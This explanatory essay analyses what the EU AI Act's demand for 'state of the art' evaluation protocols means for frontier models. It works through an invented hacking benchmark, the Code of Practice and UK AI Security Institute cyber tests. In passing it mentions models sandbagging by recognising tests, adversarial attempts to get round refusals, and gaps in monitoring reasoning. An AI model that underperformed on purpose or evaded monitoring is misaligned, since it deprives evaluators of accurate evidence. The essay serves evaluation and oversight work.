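# Standardised evaluation protocols for frontier AI models: what counts as state of the art and who decides

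## The legal requirement and how a model evaluation works

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the companies behind the most capable AI models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". According to the text from the Council of the EU, companies must include adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and document it. The aim is to find and reduce systemic risks, which are harms large enough to affect the whole European market, such as harms to public health or security.

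Article 55 does not identify a protocol or a tool, or appoint anyone to choose them. A maker of lorry brakes can look up the test speed and permitted stopping distance in a numbered regulation, but a company with a new AI model has only the words "standardised" and "state of the art", and must work out for itself what would satisfy an inspector.

The wording is grammatically ambiguous. "Standardised" may describe only the protocols or also the tools, and "reflecting the state of the art" may describe only the tools or also the protocols. The European Commission's *General FAQ*, a guidance page, rephrases the requirement as "standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools", which would let a company follow an old, settled protocol as long as its software was up to date. On the wider reading, the protocol itself would have to be settled enough to count as standard and new enough to count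 as state of the art, which is much harder in a field that changes every few months. The Commission enforces these rules, so its reading matters in practice, but it concedes that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Whom the duty binds, and since when

The duty falls on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose model can do many different kinds of task. Under Article 51, such a model counts as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

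Capability is hard to measure, so the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion basic calculations). CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above this threshold in July 2025.

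A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can contest the presumption in the same notification by arguing that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold. If the Commission accepts the argument, they end when it informs the provider. Open-source models are not exempt. A firm that adapts another company's model is usually not covered by the rules, because the Commission treats it as a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute.

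Article 51 mentions benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, as one way to tell whether a model is capable enough to fall under the regime. It also instructs the Commission to supplement those benchmarks when the thresholds would otherwise lag behind the state of the art. Oddly, Article 55, which covers how providers must then test those models, contains no matching instruction to keep the tests current.

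The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission promised to cooperate during the first year with companies that had signed its voluntary code, and its enforcement powers, including fines, began on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but it remains in force, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law. An introductory recital to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), restates that the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models.

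### One evaluation, taken apart

An invented example shows what a protocol would have to settle. Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to know whether the model could break into computers. The company picks a benchmark called Fifty Locks, which consists of fifty small simulated servers. Each server has a security flaw and holds a secret string of characters in a protected file. The model "opens a lock" by submitting the right string. The company has decided in advance that if a model opens half the locks, it will sell that model only with extra safeguards.

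The fifty servers are the task set. Their quality depends on how closely they resemble real servers and on whether anyone has published the solutions. If a walkthrough for one of them was on the web when the company gathered its training data, the model may reproduce the published answer rather than work it out.

The result also depends on which version of the model is tested, because a model usually has more than one. Our company has one version that follows almost any instruction and another that it has trained to refuse dangerous requests. Given the same plain instruction, the first version opens 12 locks and the second opens 4. Both results are correct, but the first is relevant to what could happen if someone got round the safeguards, and the second to what an ordinary customer would see.

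A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness, which is software that runs the text as a command on the simulated server, passes back the result, and repeats until the model submits a string or runs out of turns. The harness can cap the score without anyone noticing. If it stops after 30 turns, no model can open a lock that takes 50.

Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out a model's full ability. The company's engineers tell the obedient version to keep notes, give it a password-guessing program and allow it more computing time per step. It now opens about 20 locks instead of 12, although the model itself has not changed. Evaluators therefore worry about low scores in particular, because a low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers gave up early, and a determined attacker would keep trying.

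Models generate text partly at random, so a model may open a lock on one attempt and fail to open it on the next. The company therefore has the model try each lock ten times. Of the 500 attempts, 200 succeed.

Each string is either right or wrong, but somebody still has to decide how to combine ten attempts at the same lock. If the company averages over all attempts, the score is 40%. If it counts a lock as open when at least one attempt in ten worked, 31 of the 50 locks are open and the score is 62%. Under the second rule, even a lock that the model opens only one time in ten has a chance of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, of counting as open. Either rule can be appropriate, because the 62% better describes an intruder who can try all night unnoticed, and the 40% one whose first mistake sets off an alarm.

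The last step is the statistical summary. Forty per cent is an estimate from fifty particular locks, and another fifty of the same sort would give a somewhat different figure. To measure this uncertainty, a statistician takes the success rate on each lock, calculates how widely those fifty rates spread (their standard deviation, here 0.40) and divides by the square root of the number of locks. That gives 0.40/√50, or about 0.057. Roughly two such units on either side of the estimate make a 95% confidence interval, which runs from 29% to 51%. Treating the 500 attempts as 500 separate pieces of evidence would give an interval of 36% to 44%, which is too narrow because ten attempts at one lock mostly give information about that lock.

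The same model, tested on the same locks, can fall on either side of the company's 50% line depending on the scoring rule. Under the averaging rule, the model is safely below the line if we use the shortcut, but the proper interval just includes the line. Under the one-in-ten rule, the model is well over the line, and the company owes the public extra safeguards.

A benchmark, a tool and a protocol each determine a different part of a model evaluation. The benchmark consists of the tasks and the check applied to each answer. The tool is the software, mainly the harness but also any program that computes the results. The protocol is the written procedure that settles everything else.

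| Part | In the example | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Fifty simulated servers | Benchmark |
| Model version | The version without refusals | Protocol |
| Harness | Software that runs the model's commands | Tool, with the turn limit set in the protocol |
| Elicitation | Notes, password guesser, extra computing time | Protocol, with the means supplied by tools |
| Number of runs | Ten per lock | Protocol |
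| Scoring | Right or wrong string, then an average | Benchmark for one attempt, protocol for the combination |
| Statistical summary | 40%, interval 29% to 51% | Protocol, with the arithmetic done by a tool |

In practice, the line between a benchmark and a protocol is less clear. People who build a benchmark often supply a harness and recommend a number of runs, both of which are parts of a protocol. The distinction still has some legal significance, because Article 55 refers to "protocols" and "tools". A provider that reports its score on a famous benchmark but leaves out the other rows of the table has not obviously followed any protocol.

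### Kinds of evaluation

Fifty Locks is one of several types of test. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025), an unofficial guide to the EU's voluntary code for these models, lists eight evaluation methods. Four need an introduction here.

The simplest evaluation is a question set. Testers ask the model several hundred questions, for example on network security, and compare its answers with an answer key. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but a model that can explain a security flaw may be unable to exploit one.

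Agent tasks close some of that gap by having the model act. In Fifty Locks, for example, the model issues commands, receives the results and plans its next step, so the harness matters far more than it does for a list of questions. Methods for this kind of evaluation are still being developed. One part of a recent European Commission tender is for technical help with evaluating the safety and security of AI agents.

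In red-teaming, people (or other models) try to make the model fail. A red team might spend a week looking for a wording that gets the refusing version of our invented model to attack a server. Article 55 explicitly requires this kind of adversarial testing, but it is hard to standardise because good testers improvise. A protocol can set the testers' hours, required skills and level of access, but it can hardly specify which attacks they will think of.

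Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps people do a task. Researchers might recruit sixty beginners, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and count how many in each group manage to open a lock within a day. These studies come closest to the real worry, which is what people could do with the model that they could not do without it, but they are slow and need many participants. If 18 people succeed with the model and 12 without it, the gap is 20 percentage points, but with groups that small the 95% confidence interval runs from about minus 5 to plus 45 points.

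### Codes, standards and the presumption of conformity

EU legislators often write a duty in general terms and leave the technical detail to other documents. Article 55 leaves this detail to two kinds of document.

A code of practice is a set of commitments that companies may choose to sign. Under Article 56, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, organises the drafting. It may invite providers and national authorities to take part, with support from academics, civil society and others. The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, and its safety and security chapter includes signatories' commitments on model evaluations. Meta announced that it would not sign, but it remains bound by Article 55.

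A harmonised standard is a technical standard that one of the European standardisation organisations writes at the Commission's request. Like the code, it is voluntary, but it has a different legal effect. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that the company complies with the law until one of them shows otherwise. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so a standard for testing hacking ability would not help a company whose tests for biological risk were poor.

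If a harmonised standard prescribed Fifty Locks, ten runs per lock and the averaging rule, a company that followed it exactly would no longer have to argue that its hacking test was good enough. Without such a standard, a company that has signed the code can show how its test fits the code's commitments. A company that has not signed has to persuade the Commission that its own method is an adequate alternative.

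Under Article 55(2), providers "may rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, but only the standard gives them a presumption of conformity. The legislators thus meant the code as an interim measure. Commentators sometimes blur the two instruments; CSET, for example, describes the presumption as something the code offers and as a strong reason to sign. It is unclear how long the interim period will last. The European Union acknowledged in its 2026 amending law that the standards were late for high-risk AI systems, a separate category under the Act that covers uses such as recruitment and policing.

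### The candidates

Several groups could define the phrase in Article 55, and most of them already have some role under the rules. Developers run the evaluations and may help to draft the codes. Standards bodies can produce the only document that carries a presumption of conformity. The AI Office oversees the code and assesses whether it is adequate. If the Office finds it inadequate, the Commission may issue common rules. National AI institutes, which governments have set up to test advanced models, have an international network. Signatories of the code are to consider information from this network when they identify risks, provided that the AI Office has endorsed the network for that purpose. Independent experts sit on the Act's scientific panel, where they may not take instructions from anyone and must declare their interests publicly. Another view is that nobody should define the phrase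 yet, because the science of evaluation is too young to standardise.

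## What "state of the art" means in law and in the EU Code of Practice

The phrase "state of the art" is much older than AI law. German lawyers still use a reading from 1978, when the country's constitutional court had to decide whether a law about nuclear reactors was too vague.

### Three levels in German law

In December 1972 the German authorities granted a first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of existing science and technology. A court in North Rhine-Westphalia thought that parliament owed the public more concrete criteria for such reactors, and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court, which disagreed and upheld the statute in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978).

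The judges described the options for a legislature that wants its law to keep up with technology. It can refer to "generally recognized technical rules". An agency or court then only has to find out what most practising technicians think, which is fairly easy, but majority opinion lags behind the technology. The legislature can instead refer to the "state of the art", which a method can meet without general recognition or practical confirmation. This reduces the lag, but agencies and courts then have the harder job of establishing and assessing the technical facts themselves. The Atomic Energy Act went further by referring to existing scientific knowledge, which in the judges' view obliged the authorities to aim for the best possible protection.

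For a hacking test like the invented Fifty Locks, the first level would be what most evaluators do, and the second would be the leading method, even if only one laboratory uses it.

DVGW, the German gas and water industry's technical association, reports that legal writers have counted about forty variants of such open clauses in German legislation, and that the Kalkar decision was the first to set out a "three-level theory" of them.

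The judges rejected the complaint about vagueness because they thought precision would be worse. They reasoned that rigid safety rules, if anyone could write them at all, would hold back technical development and be a "regression at the expense of safety". They acknowledged that a legislature that uses an open term leaves the difficult work of making it precise to the administrative authorities, and to the courts if somebody sues.

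Article 55 works differently from the regime at Kalkar, where a licensing authority had to decide what the science required before anyone could build. The AI Act does not require a licence for models. A provider decides for itself which evaluation is good enough and places its model on the market, and the AI Office may disagree later. German case law does not bind the EU's courts, but the three levels are useful for comparing the other definitions.

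### The standards bodies' definition, and Article 8

Standards bodies use "state of the art" in a more modest sense. ISO/IEC's *Standardization and related activities* (2004), the basic vocabulary shared by the international organisations ISO and IEC, defines it as a "developed stage of technical capability at a given time", based on "relevant consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". Its latest review, completed in February 2026, confirmed that the vocabulary is still current. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, reproduces the definition in its entry *state of the art* (2013).

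The word "consolidated" matters because it excludes findings that are not yet established. A prompting trick that one laboratory discovered last month may be the best way to bring out a model's hacking ability, but it would not yet qualify. This caution fits the vocabulary's origins in trade. The foreword to an earlier edition, ISO/IEC's *Standardization and related activities* (1996), traces the vocabulary to a United Nations commission that wanted to remove trade barriers, and exporters need definitions that will still apply when their goods arrive.

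The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's dictionary entry *state of the art* gives the same definition and adds a note. According to the note, the state of the art embodies what people currently and generally accept as good practice in technology and medicine, and it need not be the most technologically advanced solution. This meaning is close to the first German level, although the entry uses the name of the second.

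The AI Act uses the phrase in two forms. Article 8, on high-risk systems such as recruitment software, refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 55, on the most capable models, refers only to the "state of the art". Because the Act words these two duties differently, the more natural reading is that the omission matters, and that an evaluation method can be state of the art under Article 55 before the field as a whole has accepted it. The omission could also be loose drafting, but a provider that relies on that less demanding reading takes a risk until the Court of Justice rules on the point.

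| Phrase | Where it stands | What a method needs in order to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised technical rules | German law, first level | Support from most practitioners |
| State of the art | German law, second level | Technical merit, without general recognition |
| Existing scientific knowledge | German law, third level | To keep pace with science itself |
| State of the art | ISO/IEC Guide 2 | A basis in consolidated findings |
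| Generally acknowledged state of the art | AI Act, Article 8 | General acknowledgement, which the article leaves undefined |
| Best practice | Code of Practice | Acceptance among providers |
| State of the art | Code of Practice | A place at the forefront, beyond best practice |

### "Standardised" against "state of the art"

Article 55 is hard to place on this scale because it requires protocols to be both "standardised" and "state of the art". Agreeing on a standard method usually takes years, so "standardised" belongs near the first German level, while "state of the art" is the name of the second.

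The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models (those at or near the highest capability available), faces this conflict when it tracks how fast models are improving at hacking. It gives each model at most 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) per task, which limits how long the model can keep trying. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a post the Institute published in May 2026, explains that the limit is deliberately low so that results stay comparable over time, and that it understates what the models can do. The fixed limit therefore makes the protocol standard but leaves it behind the state of the art. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the Institute cannot calculate its measure at all.

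Evaluators could standardise the parts of an evaluation that go out of date slowly, such as how to handle uncertainty and what to record, and leave the tasks and elicitation methods free to change. The Code of Practice roughly follows this approach, although the way it defines its terms complicates matters.

### Three terms in the Code's glossary

Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts chaired the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) distinguishes three grades of method in its glossary.

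"Best practice" means what providers of models with systemic risk accept among themselves, at a given time, as the best way to assess and reduce that risk. "State of the art" means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A measure is "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for its purpose, whether it achieves that purpose through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

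A recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, narrows that flexibility. In it, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Measure 3.2 removes the choice for model evaluations by requiring them to be "at least state-of-the-art". The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, observes that this is the only one of the Code's evolving standards expressly required for evaluations.

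Because the Code places the state of the art beyond best practice, providers as a group cannot decide what counts as state of the art. If every signatory tested for hacking ability with the same set of multiple-choice questions, their agreement would show that the question set was best practice, but not that it was state of the art. A better agent test from a single university laboratory could be evidence that it was not. In most industries, a company under investigation can defend itself by pointing out that its competitors do the same thing. Under the Code's definition, that defence comes close to admitting that the company fell short of the state of the art.

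The sensible reading of the definition is that providers' agreement is never sufficient to make a method state of the art, and that a good method does not lose that status by becoming popular. A literal reading leads to an absurd result. If the university's agent test were so good that every provider adopted it and accepted it as best, it would become best practice, and the state of the art would have to lie beyond it, even if nobody had invented anything better. Another recital supports the sensible reading, since it calls for interpretation in light of the chapter's purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

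A more serious worry about new methods is that a technique at the forefront of research may be wrong. The standards bodies use the word "consolidated" to keep such techniques out. The Code's definition has no equivalent, but the Code separately requires evaluations to be scientifically rigorous. It therefore relies on rigour, rather than consensus, to exclude unsound methods, which makes the three criteria of Appendix 3.1, discussed below, especially important.

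The Code requires providers to keep a record of their reasons for choosing a particular best-practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative method, and to show it to the AI Office on request. A provider can also argue that an alternative achieves equal or better safety more efficiently, in which case the recitals treat the alternative as an advance in the state of the art. According to the memo *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to decide what qualifies, how to resolve competing claims, or when new evidence should change what regulators expect. The memo proposes looking to the wider community of experts.

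Signatories must also adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which sets out how they manage risk. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, drafted one for an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the Code. In the resulting *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), the drafters say they do not believe it is state of the art, so filling in the Code's headings is evidently not enough to meet the requirement.

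The Code is nonetheless the best official guide providers have. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed all of it, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. According to that chapter's statement of objectives, however, adherence is not conclusive evidence that a provider has complied with the Act.

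The definition changes as the field advances, while the Code's text stays the same until it is revised. A statement issued the day the Code was published, and available on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act site, called on the Commission to set up regular reviews of the safety and security chapter, for example every two years, with input from independent experts. Two years is a long time in AI evaluation, though the statement would also allow updates outside the regular cycle in very rare cases.

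### What an evaluation must look like

Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 set out a signatory's duties. The appendix applies in full when the signatory carries out a complete risk assessment, which it must do at least before placing the model on the market and again when developments have materially undermined its earlier conclusions. Between these assessments, it continues to run lighter tests, which need not follow the appendix.

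Under Measure 3.2, the provider examines what the model can do, what it tends to do, what its tools and access allow it to do, and what effects it has. Part of this work must be open-ended, with testers exploring the model for behaviour that nobody had thought to test for, which is very different from following a standardised protocol.

#### Rigour

Appendix 3.1 then asks for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

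An evaluation has internal validity if its results are as accurate as science allows within the test itself. Samwald and colleagues give examples of how a provider might show this: using large enough samples, measuring statistical significance and power (the chance that a test detects a real difference), keeping test questions out of the training data, re-running the test under varied conditions, and reading through what the model did. In Fifty Locks, a leaked walkthrough or a low turn limit would undermine internal validity.

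External validity requires test results to be a usable proxy for how the model would behave outside the test. A provider can support this by documenting the test environment, how varied it is, and where it differs from real conditions. Listing those differences honestly therefore counts in the provider's favour, although it may also show that the test supports only a modest conclusion.

Under the Code, reproducibility means that other people can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Peer review, independent repetition or a secure release of enough material to the AI Office would demonstrate it, so an evaluation can be reproducible even if the public sees none of it.

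#### Elicitation and safeguards

Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and that minimises the risk of testers giving up too early or the model deceiving them. For instance, a model might recognise the test and underperform on purpose (sandbagging).

The appendix also sets two minimum requirements, which are its most concrete part. First, testers must match the elicitation that the relevant attackers could manage. If the provider's own risk scenario features a criminal gang with a few skilled programmers and money for computing time, a test in which one engineer types plain instructions is inadequate. Second, testers must match the expected use. If customers will run the model inside software that lets it browse the web and execute code, testers need to give it the same tools. Neither requirement specifies a technique, and both become stricter as attackers improve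 and products gain features, without any change to the text.

Developers' own publications partly show how far they had got by late 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares published reports on models from eight developers with this appendix. It records practices such as flexible token limits in hacking tests and, in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, scores that count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Such reports show that a developer adjusted the computing effort, but it is harder to establish from outside whether that effort matched a real attacker's.

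If the provider's case for release relies on safeguards, Appendix 3.3 requires the provider to test those too, including against deliberate attempts to break them. The more the case depends on a particular safeguard, the broader and deeper the testing must be. If a company justified selling our hypothetical hacking model only on the grounds that it refuses dangerous requests, the company would have to try to get around those refusals, for example by rephrasing requests or retraining the model to comply.

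#### People, access and time

Appendix 3.4 requires the evaluation team to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. The drafters list several signs of qualification: a doctorate or equivalent experience, the design of an evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used, and three years' work in the field. The team must have suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its written reasoning and internal signals. It also needs computing power, engineers who can find software bugs that lower the scores, and enough time. As an example, the drafters say at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

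The appendix gives four weeks as an example, so a shorter evaluation is not automatically a breach. Still, it is one of the few figures in the appendix that an inspector could check against the dates of an evaluation.

Appendix 3.5 requires a provider to use adequately qualified independent external evaluators in addition to its own staff. The glossary defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and being free to reach one's own conclusions. External evaluators should get the same kind of access, information and time as the internal team, and the provider may not store or analyse their test runs without permission.

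A provider can skip the external evaluators in two cases. The first is if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already accepted. The second is if it searched early (for example, with a public call open for 20 business days), promptly notified the evaluators it had found, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, but the appendix doesn't specify by how much. The second exemption is reasonable if qualified evaluators are scarce, but it also means that a shortage of evaluators lowers the requirement.

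#### No named benchmark

The Code's evaluation provisions do not name a benchmark or harness, or set a minimum number of runs. The chapter's appendix on protecting models from theft is more specific, listing multi-factor authentication, the network standard 802.1x and encryption with at least 256-bit security. The evaluation appendix gives figures only for the testers' experience and working time. This is presumably because computer security has conventions that will last a few years, whereas a list of AI benchmarks might have been out of date before the first signatory used it.

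### Where benchmark scores do decide

Benchmark scores have a direct legal consequence in one part of the chapter, Appendix 2, which lets a provider treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if its scores compare well with those of a "safe reference model".

The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. The provider must also know the model well enough, which the Code assumes if the provider built it, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must then pass three checks. First, the provider must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. Second, the new model's scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", which must be at least state of the art, must all be no higher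 than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. Third, there must be no known difference in design, capabilities or safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

If a model passes, its provider does not need external evaluators for that risk and need not give outside researchers the post-release access required for other models. If the model passes for every identified risk, the provider also does not have to update its report every six months.

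A new flagship will seldom qualify, because its maker built it to score higher. The rule mostly helps smaller or cheaper models in the same family as one that has already been through the full process. That seems sensible, but it depends on the benchmark distinguishing the two models. If both score 98% on an ageing test, which is known as saturation, their equal scores are weak evidence about whether one is more dangerous. The requirement that the benchmark be state of the art is presumably meant to exclude such tests.

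Noise also makes it difficult to compare models. If two models each solve about 40% of tasks, a tester needs roughly 740 independent tasks per model to measure the difference between them to within five percentage points either way at 95% confidence, or somewhat fewer if both attempt the same tasks. It is easy to assemble 740 questions, but 740 simulated servers are not light-weight, so the rule nudges providers towards question sets, which measure dangerous ability less directly. The rule could also reward a poor test, since a noisy benchmark is unlikely to show a clear difference between any two models. Appendix 2 guards against that by requiring a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement error, but it does not specify how wide.

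The rule also allows some drift, because minor increases in capability do not matter if they bring no material increase in risk. Appendix 2 does not expressly stop a provider from accepting model B by comparison with model A, completing B's assessment without outside evaluators, and then using B as the reference for model C. The change at each step could be negligible even if the total change from A to C was not. The third check would catch this if the provider noticed it, and the AI Office would see the justification at each step.

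### What the provider must report

The provider submits the evidence to the AI Office in a "Model Report", normally by the time it places the model on the market. Measure 7.3, which sets out the report's contents, is the closest thing in the Code to a standardised protocol.

The provider must hand over all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, along with the tasks, how it ran and scored them, and how it elicited the model's capabilities. It must compare the scores with human scores where applicable, and across model versions and test settings. The company behind the Fifty Locks test would have to report the roughly 20 locks that the obedient version opened with better tools, as well as the 4 that the refusing version opened. The report must also compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when the model is fully elicited, and describe the access and resources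 that internal and external evaluators had.

At least five random samples of inputs and outputs must accompany each relevant evaluation, so that an outsider can form an independent view. Five is enough to catch gross failures. If the harness had crashed in half of all attempts, five random samples would include at least one crash 97% of the time, but only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5) if it had crashed in one attempt out of ten. The AI Office can ask for more, and 30 samples would raise the 41% to about 96%.

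Where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, the provider publishes a summary that describes the results at a high level and may leave out sensitive commercial information. The AI Office may therefore learn in detail what each major provider treats as state of the art, while everyone else, including competitors and academics, has to infer it.

### A simulated network attack under the three criteria

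One test shows how much the criteria leave to judgement. The AI Security Institute built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. The Institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which the Institute published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the whole attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May the Institute reported that a later snapshot of the same model had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

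Did the model get better between the two tests? That is a matter of internal validity, and it turns on the sample size. With so few attempts the simplest formula for a confidence interval behaves badly (a model that failed ten times out of ten would get an interval of zero width), so statisticians often prefer the Wilson interval. For a success rate p in n attempts, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

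(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10, this gives an interval of about 11% to 60%, and for 6 in 10, about 31% to 83%. A single underlying success rate anywhere from about 31% to 60% is therefore compatible with both results.

Comparing the two rates directly is fairer than checking whether their intervals overlap, because intervals can overlap even when the rates differ. If the checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would split the nine successes at least this unevenly between the two sets of ten attempts about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. The rise from 3 to 6 is therefore weak evidence by itself that the newer checkpoint is stronger. It may well be stronger, because it also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%, testers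 would need about 40 attempts per checkpoint. The Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its April tests, so 40 attempts could use up to 4 billion tokens per checkpoint, which shows how expensive the Code's requirement of an adequate computing budget can be.

The budget also matters for elicitation, because the model was still improving when it reached the limit. The AI Security Institute expects that it would do better with a larger budget, so an attacker who had one might succeed more often than 3 in 10 times.

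Other test conditions limit external validity by making attacks easier. By the Institute's account, its simulated networks lack the active defenders and defensive software that real ones often have, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. The networks are also small, and the attacker already has a way in when the test starts. The staff conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself, but they cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The Code gives documenting such differences as an example of good practice. Even with them documented, the 3 in 10 figure is not an estimate for a real company, because nobody knows how much the missing defenders raise it or the token limit lowers it.

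The Wilson intervals measure only the uncertainty about how often a checkpoint would finish this one simulated network under these conditions. If the Institute ran the same attack ten thousand times, the intervals would shrink almost to a point, but the uncertainty about real networks would not change.

To reproduce the test, another laboratory would need the simulated network, the harness, the token limit and the right checkpoint of the model. The checkpoint is easy to overlook because both versions were called Claude Mythos Preview. A laboratory that repeated the April test on the May checkpoint might get 6 in 10 and wrongly conclude that the Institute had made a mistake. Measure 7.6 of the Code also requires a provider to update its Model Report when further training has materially changed a model's capabilities. With ten attempts per checkpoint, the provider and the AI Office could reasonably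 disagree about whether that had happened.

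## The view that developers' own practice sets the standard

With no harmonised standard to follow, a company testing a new model will mostly look at what its competitors have recently published. The Code defines "best practice" as what providers accept among themselves and treats the state of the art as going beyond it, but Article 55 does not make this distinction. One can therefore argue that the leading companies' methods are the state of the art, and that the law should require companies to explain their methods but not prescribe them.

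### The case for leaving it to developers

Developers have far better access to their models than anyone else. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for OpenAI's flagship model, describes a test in which the company's security experts told Astra to break into a widely used web browser and then only supervised. The model had web access and could use up to 64 subordinate agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack against a build that lacked some of the normal protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. To repeat this test, an outsider would need a large computing budget and a version of the model that does not refuse.

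However, the gap in access is partly the companies' own doing. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Astra, for how easily people could monitor it. According to OpenAI, the Institute had limited time and could not complete the agent-task part of its work. The Institute also found that up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing on long simulated attacks. Developers can narrow the gap by giving outside testers more time and fuller records. Their better access is therefore a good reason for them to run the tests, but a weaker reason to let them decide what counts as a good test.

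Developers can also change their methods quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that, given expert assessments and test results from the previous few days, the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra. "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's risk policy, the Preparedness Framework. By 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached this level and had retired the tests it used for the level below. No standards committee could revise a protocol in four weeks. The conclusion also went against OpenAI's commercial interests, because the company then restricted access to the model's most advanced hacking functions, at first to a group of testers, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains.

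The Frontier Model Forum is the organisation closest to this view. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the industry-supported non-profit in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. One of its three mandates is to identify best practices and support the development of standards, so it presumably expects its members' practice to inform standards rather than replace them.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how developers, mainly the Forum's members, test for dangerous capabilities. The least demanding approach is to compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe, which is also the idea behind the Code's "similarly safe or safer" rule. If the comparison is inconclusive, developers can test whether the model supplies a skill that experts think attackers lack, such as laboratory technique. The most demanding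 approach is to simulate a large part of an attack, with some novices using the model and others working without it. Developers often combine these approaches.

The Frontier Model Forum calls this a snapshot of a fast-moving field and adds that any method that "rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid". This is the closest it comes to saying that developers should choose. But someone has to judge whether a method is rigorous, and under the AI Act the AI Office can disagree with the developer about that. The Forum does not appear to have made this argument to the EU in a published consultation response. Its *Publications* page lists five public comments, including one on a draft American testing standard, all sent to American authorities.

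### Disclosure without a prescribed method

California has written much of this approach into law. SB 53 (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company approaches national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". It must also describe how the company sets the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, assesses whether a model has reached them, and uses outside assessors. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment. The statute does not name a benchmark, prescribe an elicitation method or set a passing score.

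Lawmakers amended New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to bring it close to the Californian law, so it too relies on frameworks that companies write for themselves. Under both laws the developer chooses the tests, the thresholds and most of the detail, and the state can act if the developer breaks its own published rules. As the Californian law is written, a developer could comply with the clause on standards by explaining why it follows few of them.

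Article 55 requires more than disclosure. A provider could satisfy a duty to disclose by honestly describing a poor hacking test, but the test would still not reflect the state of the art. The American laws are evidence that legislators can regulate model evaluation without choosing the methods, but they do not help a provider whose methods the AI Office finds inadequate.

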